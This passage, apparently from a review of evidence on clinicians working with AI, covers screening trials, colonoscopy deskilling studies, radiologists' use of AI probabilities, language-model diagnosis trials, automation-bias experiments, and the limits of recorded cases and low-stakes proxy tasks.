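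On these figures, the software alone catches more cancers than one radiologist but also raises about nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. A screening programme has two radiologists and a way to settle disagreements, so outperforming a single radiologist doesn't mean the software would outperform the programme. The comparison needed to test complementarity, between the software alone and a radiologist who uses it, is missing.

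The same researchers then ran the system silently on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites. Its scores had shifted from those on the older images, so the threshold had to be reset. If the software had decided alone at the old threshold, it would have recalled the wrong share of women until someone noticed the error.

Researchers could also score AI alone on the images from MASAI's control group. Follow-up would reveal most of the errors, but it might miss a faint tumour that the software flagged and the radiologist dismissed if the tumour still caused no symptoms two years later.

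In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). If the AI's score passed a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Screening with this third reader did better than ordinary double reading. The design doesn't reduce the number of first readings, but it is useful for evaluation because it records the radiologists' readings and the AI's score before either could influence the other.

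### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

Germany's PRAIM study is more than four times the size of MASAI. It covered 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 sites, 260,739 of whom had their mammograms read with AI support. Two radiologists still read each examination. The software labelled images it classified as clearly normal. If a radiologist cleared an image that the software had rated very suspicious, a safety-net alert prompted a second look.

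*Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, a medical review, reports a detection rate of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. This was 17.6% higher than in the control group, which implies a control rate of about 5.7 per 1,000. The AI group also had a slightly lower recall rate.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* has a weakness, which is that examinations were not randomly assigned to be read with or without the AI. The radiologists chose whether to use it for each examination, and their reasons might have been related to cancer.

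When radiologists choose which mammograms to read with AI, comparing detection rates with and without it can be misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software is useless and radiologists find every cancer anyway. Of 100,000 mammograms, 10,000 look odd at first glance and contain 40 cancers per 1,000, while the other 90,000 contain 2 per 1,000. Radiologists open the software for 70% of the odd ones and 50% of the rest. The examinations read with AI then yield 7.1 cancers per 1,000 and the others 4.4, so a useless product appears to raise detection by more than 60%. If radiologists instead used the software mostly to get through easy images quickly, the bias could make a good product look worthless.

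The PRAIM researchers adjusted for who read the images and for the software's own rating of them, which should remove much of this bias. They couldn't adjust for anything a radiologist noticed but nobody recorded. Still, the result points the same way as that of MASAI, which was randomized. PRAIM included 119 radiologists, so its main contribution is probably to show that the gain isn't limited to MASAI's sixteen in one part of Sweden. As in MASAI, the comparison is between humans with and without AI, and the main endpoint is a finding. PRAIM is therefore evidence of augmentation and can't show complementarity.

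### A safety net in Nairobi clinics

Ordinary consultations are harder to study because patients arrive with all sorts of complaints. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an attempt to study them at Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs primary and urgent care clinics across Nairobi. Penda had already tried reminders based on decision trees, but fixed rules couldn't cover the variety of cases its clinicians see. It then tried an early language-model assistant, and some care improved, but Penda concluded that alerts had to come at the right moments and not so often that clinicians stopped reading them.

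The next version, AI Consult, works in the background while the clinician writes notes as usual. A language model checks the notes at key points in the visit. A green signal means no concern, yellow means advice the clinician may open, and red means a possible danger the clinician must look at before going on. The clinician still makes every decision.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had AI Consult and others didn't. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of whether they had got better did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, which supplied the model, ran the study with Penda, so it would be valuable for someone without a stake in the product to confirm the results.

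The error ratings depend on what the clinician wrote down, so better notes may account for part of the gain. For example, an alert might prompt a clinician to record a temperature they had already taken, which would improve the notes without changing the care.

The lack of a clear effect on recovery is also hard to interpret. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. If 4% normally fail to recover and better decisions reduce this to 3.6%, a trial would need about 36,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could easily miss errors that affect recovery in only one patient in several hundred.

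The main endpoint, errors in the notes, is a process measure rather than a patient outcome such as recovery. The study again compares humans alone with humans using AI, so it can show only augmentation. It is also unclear what AI alone would mean in this setting, because the model reads what the clinician has written. If the clinician never asked about chest pain, the model would lack that information, so its score would partly measure the clinician's questions. A real test of AI alone would require the system to interview the patient and order the tests.

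### Certified software that saved time

The ALLIANCE trial, reported in September 2026, tested Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for sale in Europe as a medical device since March 2025. The trial involved no real patients, so strictly it is a recorded-case experiment. But it is one of the few tests of a diagnostic product that hospitals can already buy, and it included all three ways of deciding.

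Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues recruited 82 physicians at seven hospitals in Germany and Norway. Only about a quarter were rheumatologists. Each physician diagnosed three written cases of rheumatic disease taken from published reports. Half of the physicians could use Prof. Valmed, and the others could use anything except a language model, according to the registry entry that Syfrah reproduces. The results are in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The figures below come from MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

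| | Right diagnosis ranked first | Right diagnosis among three | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 35.0% | 39.2% | 206 seconds |
| Prof. Valmed alone | 33.3% | 47.6% | – |
| Physicians with Prof. Valmed | 33.3% | 49.2% | 94 seconds |

Physicians with the software showed neither augmentation nor complementarity on the main measure. On the looser measure, they scored 10 points higher than physicians with usual resources and 1.6 points higher than the software alone, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Because there were only three cases, the percentages also depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

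Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that physicians in the AI group scored 22.2% before they had any help and 33.3% with AI, while the control group rose from 23.3% to 35.0% by looking things up in the usual way. If the researchers had tested only the AI group, before and after, they would have credited the software with a gain of 11 points, even though the control group gained about as much without it.

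The software saved time that a busy doctor could spend on the patient, which may be worthwhile, but not if doctors saved it by checking less. Physicians with the software reported average confidence of 57% but were right 33% of the time, and exploratory analyses suggested that many relied on it too much. The software didn't eliminate overconfidence, but it didn't create it either, since the control group was also overconfident.

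An earlier trial by some of the same researchers had a different result. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) found that medical students with a language model were more accurate than both students without it and the model alone, but took longer, 505 seconds per case against 287. Perhaps the students used the extra time to question the model's suggestions, but the two trials differ in too many ways to be sure.

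### Did Polish doctors lose their skill?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The usual measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Detection software analyzes the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth.

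Four Polish centres installed such software at the end of 2021 for a randomised trial. From then on it switched itself on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked back at the examinations in roughly the three months before the software arrived and the three months after:

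| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Wang and Baiocchi would call the 6-point fall in unaided detection (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) a negative skilling effect. If the fall is real, a trial that began after the software was installed would compare 25.3% detection with the software to 22.4% without it and show a gain, even though doctors had found adenomas more often before it was installed.

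Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have inflated the benefit in published trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which detection was 44.7% with software and 36.7% without. But she points out that the suggestion is hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had been using the software.

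The nineteen doctors' detection rate fell by a fifth in three months. A change in attention is a more plausible cause than forgetting what adenomas look like, because the doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they had the software, as though they were waiting for its box to appear. A doctor with that habit would miss adenomas when working without the software.

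The other possibility is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were somewhat younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of the later patients were men, who have more. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could adjust only crudely for the reason for referral, which was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

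The doctors may also have been busier. Doctors find more when they withdraw the camera slowly, and Zhou notes that the study has no data on withdrawal times. If doctors hurried because their caseloads had nearly doubled, detection would have fallen even if AI had no effect. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those high rates were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, so the harm to patients may have been small even if the fall was real.

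van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also headed *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a kinder interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who trust the software to spot growths may put their effort into other things, such as exposing hidden folds of the bowel. That would be reasonable as long as the software stays on. The Polish data offer little support for it, however, because detection with the software on was no better than it had been before. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors said that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

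A later Norwegian trial found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with detection software. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| | Before | With software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
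| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors' gain while using the software was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, a simple 95% confidence interval for the change from before to after is a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3. A loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible.

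But the Norwegian trial isn't quite a replication, because its doctors had stopped using the software altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it every few days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may wear off once doctors stop using the software. If so, both results could be right, and the risk would be greatest in hospitals that use the software only some of the time. They also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after the software was introduced. However, doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss.

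This evidence does not prove a lasting loss of skill, but a short-term lapse of attention is plausible. Randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the software would settle much of the question. Meanwhile, as a precaution, van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track results with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it turned off.

Both studies compared doctors working alone with doctors using AI. Both measured what was found rather than patients' later health, although finding more adenomas is associated with fewer later cancers. Neither study could show complementarity, because neither tested AI alone. Detection software can't steer a camera through a bowel, so AI alone could be scored only on recorded video, and only on the parts of the bowel that a doctor had chosen to film.

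### Why screening allowed such large trials

MASAI enrolled more than 100,000 women in 20 months, far more than any trial of general diagnosis covered in this section. The researchers didn't have to find participants because the Swedish programme already invited women every 18 months to two years. The invitation letters explained the trial, and a woman who didn't want to take part could say so at her visit. The ethics authority waived written consent, and only 172 of 106,106 women declined. The hospital's image archive then assigned each examination to a group automatically.

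Every woman also had the same examination, and radiologists always made the same decision, whether to recall her, so the 100,000 cases are comparable. Researchers could also check which women had cancer, because pathology reports and a regional cancer registry recorded the tumours, including those that appeared after a clear mammogram.

Finally, a radiologist still read every image. Double reading made this easy, because the trial could remove one of the two readers. Short-staffed hospitals had their own reason to take part, since they needed fewer readings.

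Colonoscopy has some of these advantages. It is a standard task, the software can switch itself on and off by date, and Polish rules allowed the trial there to waive consent. But no registry lists the adenomas that doctors miss, so researchers must rely on the ones found.

General diagnosis has fewer trials with real patients. Patients come in with many different complaints, so a study that includes everybody mixes hundreds of diagnostic tasks, while a study of a single disease soon runs short of patients. Often nobody establishes the correct diagnosis, because the patient gets better or goes to another clinic. Penda could study almost 40,000 visits because one organisation ran all the clinics on a shared electronic record, but it still had to pay physicians to judge the decisions afterwards.

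A clinic can give its doctor an AI assistant as easily as a hospital can, but replacing a doctor with AI is harder in an ordinary consultation, which has only one doctor. A screening programme can hand half of the reading to software and still have a radiologist look at every image, whereas a clinic that removes its only doctor leaves the patient with the AI alone.

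## Experiments with clinicians on recorded cases

Recorded cases make it easy to include AI alone in the comparison. Doctors or nurses judge past scans or written histories for which the researchers already have an answer, and the researchers run the AI on the same cases. Nobody's treatment depends on the result, so researchers can also deliberately give wrong advice to see who follows it, or show a doctor the same scan twice, once with the AI's help and once without.

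### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists judged X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each of several findings.

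The experiment had four conditions: radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's history, or with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. CheXpert never received the history, so the experiment could measure how much information was available only to the radiologists.

For each finding, the radiologist gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The two broad findings in the main results are cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so five chest specialists at another hospital supplied the reference answers. A finding counted as present if their average probability was above 50%. Accuracy therefore means agreement with these specialists, who could all be wrong about the same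 image. The results held under several other definitions of the reference answer, including one that kept only the cases on which the specialists were clear.

Radiologists vary widely in skill, so Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's own performance across conditions. In the largest part of the study, 159 radiologists read 15 cases in each of four conditions and never saw a case twice. Another 33 read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the AI's answers. The last 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it.

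The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. A statistical formula that combined its probabilities with a radiologist's reached 0.88, so the two together could do better than the AI alone. When radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, they moved their own estimates closer to them, shrinking the average gap by 18%, but their average error didn't fall. Seeing the patient's history reduced it by 4%.

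### Two mistakes in using the AI's answer

The average hides gains and losses that roughly cancel. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when its probability was somewhere in the middle. Someone who used the information correctly would never do worse on average for having more of it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore estimated how the radiologists were combining the two judgements, using this equation:

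log odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds without AI)

If a radiologist combined the AI's evidence with their own perfectly, b and d would both be 1, and "evidence from the AI" would include only what the AI added to what the radiologist had already seen. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. For example, if a radiologist thinks the chance of disease is 50% and the AI supplies new evidence that favours disease by nine to one, the radiologist should move to 90%. With b at 0.26, the radiologist moves only to about 64%.

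Underweighting the AI's answer alone only wastes information, because a small adjustment in the right direction is still an improvement. The harm comes from the other mistake, treating the AI's answer as independent of one's own when both come from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, and for one image a radiologist puts the chance at 50% and the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is above the 10% base rate, a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence becomes more suspicious. But if the AI usually gives 60% to images that radiologists put at 50%, then 30% is lower than expected, and the radiologist should become less suspicious.

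Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by the effect this second mistake would have. Error is the distance, in percentage points, between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in error when the AI was shown |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, not too far | 25.1% | 9.5 lower |
| Moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | 3.2 higher |
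| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | 4.2 higher |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to about a quarter of a point, which is why the average showed nothing.

The radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI confidently ruled a finding out. This counts against another explanation Agarwal and colleagues considered, that radiologists were unwilling to lower a probability, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed disease. The two-mistake explanation is still less secure than the average result, because the researchers had not registered that analysis in advance and it assumes that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything that both they and the AI saw in the image.

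If the explanation is right, telling radiologists to trust the AI more is a poor remedy, because it would also make their adjustments in the wrong direction larger. They would need to learn what the AI's answer adds to their own, or let a formula combine the two.

Agarwal and colleagues also worked out the best deferral rule for detecting cloudy areas in the lungs. If missing a case costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly everything, because a radiologist's reading costs about $10. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's answer. Like other work on deferral, the calculation assumes that radiologists would read the cases passed to them the same way they read any others.

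### Which radiologists gain

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu et al., 2024) examines whether they could be identified in advance, using data on 140 of the radiologists and 15 radiological findings. According to Agarwal and colleagues, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted a radiologist's gain, although a hospital might expect the AI to help its junior and less accurate readers most.

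Part of the difficulty is that an individual's gain is hard to measure. Most of the radiologists in Yu's analysis read 30 patients with the AI and 30 without. With errors as variable as those in the experiment, chance would typically move one radiologist's measured gain on a single finding by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. If the AI had no effect, about half the radiologists would still seem to improve. Those who had been unlucky on their unaided cases would seem to improve most, which can easily make an AI seem to help the weakest radiologists.

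Daniel Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, did find one predictor. Radiologists who had a more accurate idea of their own accuracy gained more from AI advice. This makes sense, because someone who knows when they are likely to be wrong can better judge when to take advice. Before buying the software, a hospital could test for this by asking doctors to rate their confidence on old cases.

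### Doctors with a chatbot

When a language model is asked for a full assessment of a patient, researchers have to grade a written answer instead of a probability. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal aids, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group the answer came from.

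The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points higher than the doctors who had access to it.

Why they did so is unknown. They may have prompted GPT-4 badly, stuck to their first idea or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted it, but Sánchez points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. Some of the gap may also come from the scoring, because the grid gave points for every box and the researchers had refined a prompt to get GPT-4 to fill them all in. GPT-4's 92% is based on only three attempts at each of six cases.

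In a second trial, GPT-4 improved physicians' scores. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) tested how 92 physicians would manage five written cases, with new information arriving in stages. Management often has no single right answer. For example, if a scan happens to show a 2 cm lump in the lung, an immediate biopsy may suit a patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeat scans may suit one who doesn't have long to live. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, and those with only their usual aids averaged 35.7%. After adjustment, the difference was 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it.

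This is augmentation, but the graders gave credit for good answers without deducting points for bad ones, so a doctor who copied a long list of suggestions from GPT-4 would gain from the sensible ones and lose nothing for the rest. When the researchers adjusted for the length of the answers, the gain fell to 3.7 points. The answers also differed little in potential harm, which raters judged severe in 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without. So the doctors probably thought of more good options with the model's help, but they don't seem to have made fewer dangerous suggestions.

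*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review for surgeons, suggests that the two trials' results may differ because of the task, the information available, the scoring or how doctors used the model. Nobody has varied these one at a time. The management trial's finding that doctors using GPT-4 scored about as well as GPT-4 alone is also out of date, since o1-preview has doubled GPT-4's score on the same five cases and no trial has shown whether doctors using o1-preview would match its score.

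### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to fix the problem the diagnosis trial had exposed. They reused its cases and scoring but replaced the plain chatbot with a version of GPT-4 that followed a set routine. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case. The AI then wrote up where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. The doctor could discuss this comparison before giving a final answer. Of 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's assessment before making their own and 43 saw it afterwards.

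| Trial | Human alone (with usual aids) | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, plain chatbot | 74 | 92 | 76 |
| Management, plain chatbot | 36 | 44 | 43 |
| Diagnosis, AI goes first | 75 | 87 | 85 |
| Diagnosis, doctor goes first | 75 | 87 | 82 |

(The first row gives medians and the others means. Everett and colleagues give the AI's own score as 87% in their results and 90% in their abstract.)

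Both routines beat the usual aids. Everett and colleagues credit the design, since GPT-4 alone did about as well as in the earlier trial. That is plausible, but more of the doctors also used generative AI at least weekly, about 39% against 16% in the earlier trial. The 75% for human alone came from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's, not from a separate group, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again. None of the four rows shows complementarity.

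Whether doctors saw the AI's advice before or after making their own assessment made no clear difference to their total score. But doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. Early advice could still stop doctors thinking, because when the AI is better than they are, they can score well by following it. A trial in which the AI was often wrong might well favour the doctor going first.

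The doctors who went first also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them and 3% of the time when it went first. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little, and a doctor may mistake it for confirmation. A hospital could avoid this by having the model assess the case before seeing the doctor's answer. Even so, seeing the AI's assessment improved the doctors' final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

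### Planting wrong advice

The AI in the chatbot trials was usually right, so the trials reveal little about what doctors do when it is wrong. Researchers can test this by deliberately including wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience protected them only partly.

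These figures probably overstate automation bias, because the experiment compared bad advice with good advice, not with no advice. If the radiologists would have misjudged some of those mammograms without advice, the AI didn't cause all of the errors.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time unaided. An ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. On those figures, an AI that gave biased advice in about one case in five would not improve accuracy overall. Explanations showing what the biased model relied on didn't clearly help clinicians notice the problem.

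*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) examines how to test an AI tool before a hospital installs it. In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past cases and judged whether a patient was about to have an emergency. The AI's performance on these cases ranged from good to badly misleading. Participants did better with the AI on cases where it performed well, and worse with it on cases where it was badly misleading. The researchers conclude that evaluators should test people and AI together, on cases where the AI performs well, moderately and poorly.

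This approach is much more useful than reporting one average, because a hospital that knows how nurses respond to good and bad predictions can estimate the overall effect for any mixture of the two. It can find its own mixture by running the software on its patients without showing staff the predictions. The experiment's average means little, because the researchers chose how many bad predictions to include.

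Planted errors also have weaknesses. They may be easier to spot than real errors, because real errors tend to occur on cases that are hard for the doctor as well. They may also be harder to spot, if the researchers choose ones that look convincing. And participants who see a wrong answer every few cases will soon trust the system less than they would trust a product that fails once a month.

### The case for AI alone

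Recorded cases provide the best evidence for leaving the human out. In the Boston emergency study, o1 was more accurate at triage than two physicians who read the same records. The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025) reports an even more striking result, that Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 80% of 304 hard published cases in its standard setup and 85.5% in its most accurate one. MAI-DxO uses a language model to play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, argue against them and track the cost of tests. It starts with a short summary and has to ask for everything else, so it does some of the information gathering that written cases usually leave out.

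Supporters of automation can also cite the chatbot trials, in which GPT-4 alone scored well above doctors who were free to use it. Better models have since come out. Supporters can argue that if involving a doctor lowers the score and costs money, those who want to keep the doctor should have to show how the patient benefits. This argument is strong for screening a scan or suggesting a diagnosis from a complete file.

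The evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Nori and colleagues compare MAI-DxO with 21 generalist doctors who were right about 20% of the time, but these doctors could not use search engines, reference works or a language model, or ask a colleague. The cases had appeared in a medical journal because they were exceptionally difficult, and a generalist who met one at work would look things up and call a specialist. The 20% is therefore a poor estimate of what patients get now. Goh's doctors had their usual aids, so that trial's comparison of 92% for the model with 74% for the doctors is fairer, though the gap is smaller.

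Like the Boston study, the MAI-DxO comparison had no group in which doctors worked with the AI. Both studies can show that AI alone beats doctors alone on recorded cases, but neither is evidence that AI alone is better than a doctor with AI. A doctor who corrected even a few of MAI-DxO's errors would improve on it, as long as they changed fewer of its right answers to wrong ones.

### What a recorded case leaves out

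Goh and colleagues note that clinicians had selected and summarised the information in the study's cases, and they warn against concluding that a model should diagnose without supervision. Such summaries make AI alone look better than it would in practice, because a person has already decided which of the patient's remarks were worth recording. In a real consultation, the doctor might also notice something that never reaches the notes. But the AI could equally gain from being there, since it might suggest a question that a tired doctor forgot to ask. AI could also be given some of the information that only humans have today. For example, the patient history that helped Agarwal's radiologists is text, which a current language model could read.

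Disease is also far more common in most test sets than in a clinic. Suppose an AI flags 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones. If half the cases in an experiment are sick, 90% of the AI's flags are right, and doctors who follow them do well. If only 1% of patients in a clinic are sick, about 8% of the AI's flags are right. Doctors who kept following them would order many needless tests, so the experiment would have made the AI look too good. But doctors might instead learn to ignore the flags, including the correct ones. Or they might dismiss most of the false alarms, which would make them useful in a way the experiment couldn't show.

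Physicians with GPT-4 in the management trial took about two minutes longer per case. The extra time matters more in practice than in a study, because it would add about 40 minutes to the day of a doctor who sees 20 patients. A doctor without that time might stop consulting the AI and lose the benefit, or might accept its answer without reading the case properly. Accepting the answer would do harm where the doctor knows better, but where the AI is more accurate, a hurried doctor who copies it could outscore a careful one who overrides it.

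Recorded cases carry no risk of a lawsuit, so these experiments also leave out one of the main pressures on a doctor. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tried to restore some of that pressure. They gave 96 Chinese physicians ten cases adapted from the national licensing exam, along with advice from GPT-5.2, and told different groups different things about who would be responsible for mistakes. Physicians told they had full responsibility were right 59.6% of the time, almost the same as a control group at 59.2%. Those told they shared it equally with the AI's developers scored 49.6%, though this drop could be due to chance. The group that received reminders of responsibility when they disagreed with the AI did best, at 71.7%.

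These numbers are rough because each group had only 24 physicians, and reading a statement about responsibility is very different from facing a legal claim. Still, the change in wording affected accuracy more than GPT-4 did in either of the earlier chatbot trials. Real liability could lead some doctors to follow the AI, because ignoring a correct warning would look bad in court, and lead others to order every test regardless of what the AI recommends.

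An experiment on a recorded case ends with the doctor's answer, but in practice a patient can come back if the treatment fails, and the doctor can change the diagnosis. Experiments therefore probably exaggerate the harm from a first mistake, whether the doctor or the AI makes it. However, an AI's wrong suggestion can also stay in the patient's notes, where the next doctor may take it as fact.

Doctors also get to know the software over time, which an hour-long session can't reproduce. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped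 checking. Patient deaths didn't change, but deaths are too blunt a measure to show which explanation is correct. Some radiologists still rejected half of the AI's reported clots while others accepted nearly all of them, so the results of an experiment with a few dozen doctors could depend on whether those recruited happened to be cautious or trusting.

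## Low-stakes proxy tasks and whether their results carry over

A *proxy task* is a low-stakes task, usually for lay people, that researchers study in place of a high-stakes decision. Researchers use proxy tasks because doctors and judges are expensive to recruit, whereas hundreds of people will do a proxy task online within days. These tasks have been good at revealing the mistakes people make with AI, but they are poor predictors of how much a hospital or court would gain from using it.

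### Why researchers use them

Cost is the most obvious reason to use low-stakes proxy tasks. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) paid people $15 for a session of about an hour and collected 35,613 judgements from 416 of them. The ALLIANCE trial, with 82 physicians and three cases each, produced about 250.

In a proxy task, researchers also know the right answer to every question, so they can measure exactly how well the AI does alone. In the Dane County trial, no group of defendants had bail set by the risk score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only give a range for how well the score would have done.

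Researchers who simulate an AI can also decide when it is wrong. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) wrote the simulated AI's answers themselves and placed its six errors at the same points in a series of 24 questions for every participant. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of such experiments, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) warn that real models behave in complicated ways, so the results may not apply to a real product if the invented answers are unrealistic.

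Finally, nobody goes to jail or misses a diagnosis because of a proxy experiment, but the participants still need protection. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they obtained no ethics review and had no explicit consent procedure, although some of their material concerned deception and harmful acts.

### Changing the people or changing the task

Some experiments put a high-stakes question to lay people. Participants might read a real defendant's age and criminal record, then predict whether police will arrest that person again. The subject is the same as in court, but the participants have no training and their answers don't affect the defendant.

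Other experiments use a different task with the same structure. Participants label pictures, schedule appointments or check facts, and they can accept or reject an AI's answer, as a radiologist can. Vaccaro and colleagues describe tasks like this that use hotel reviews and bird pictures.

Results from tasks that ask people to make forecasts about real defendants can look more relevant to court decisions than they are, because the tasks seem closer to what happens in court. Lai and colleagues found that researchers often choose a task because a dataset is available, which is one reason so many have studied reoffending. Many of the tasks require expertise, but the participants are seldom experts.

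The survey proposes four dimensions for comparing tasks. *Risk* is what depends on the decision. *Expertise* is the training it requires. *Subjectivity* is how far the right answer depends on who is judging. The remaining dimension is whether the AI imitates human judgement ("emulation") or finds patterns that people can't easily see ("discovery"). Here is how some of the tasks compare:

| Task | Risk to others | Expertise | Subjectivity | Source of the right answer |
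|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sets bail | High | High | Judges weigh the two errors differently | Later events, partly hidden |
| Lay person forecasts rearrest | None | Little | Low | Later events |
| Lay person names the animal in a picture | None | Little | Low | Human labels |
| Radiologist reads an old X-ray | None | High | Some | Often a panel of specialists |

People may be very good at correcting an AI's picture labels and still be bad at correcting its forecasts. Human judgement defines the right label for a picture, so if an AI labels a horse as a cow, almost anyone can see the mistake. But nobody can tell just by looking at a defendant's file whether that person will be arrested in the next year.

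A proxy task can easily leave out the subjectivity of real decisions. A game with a fixed scoring rule has one correct policy, so any departure from it is a mistake, whereas a judge who overrides an algorithm's recommendation may do so because of a difference in values.

### Lay forecasts of reoffending

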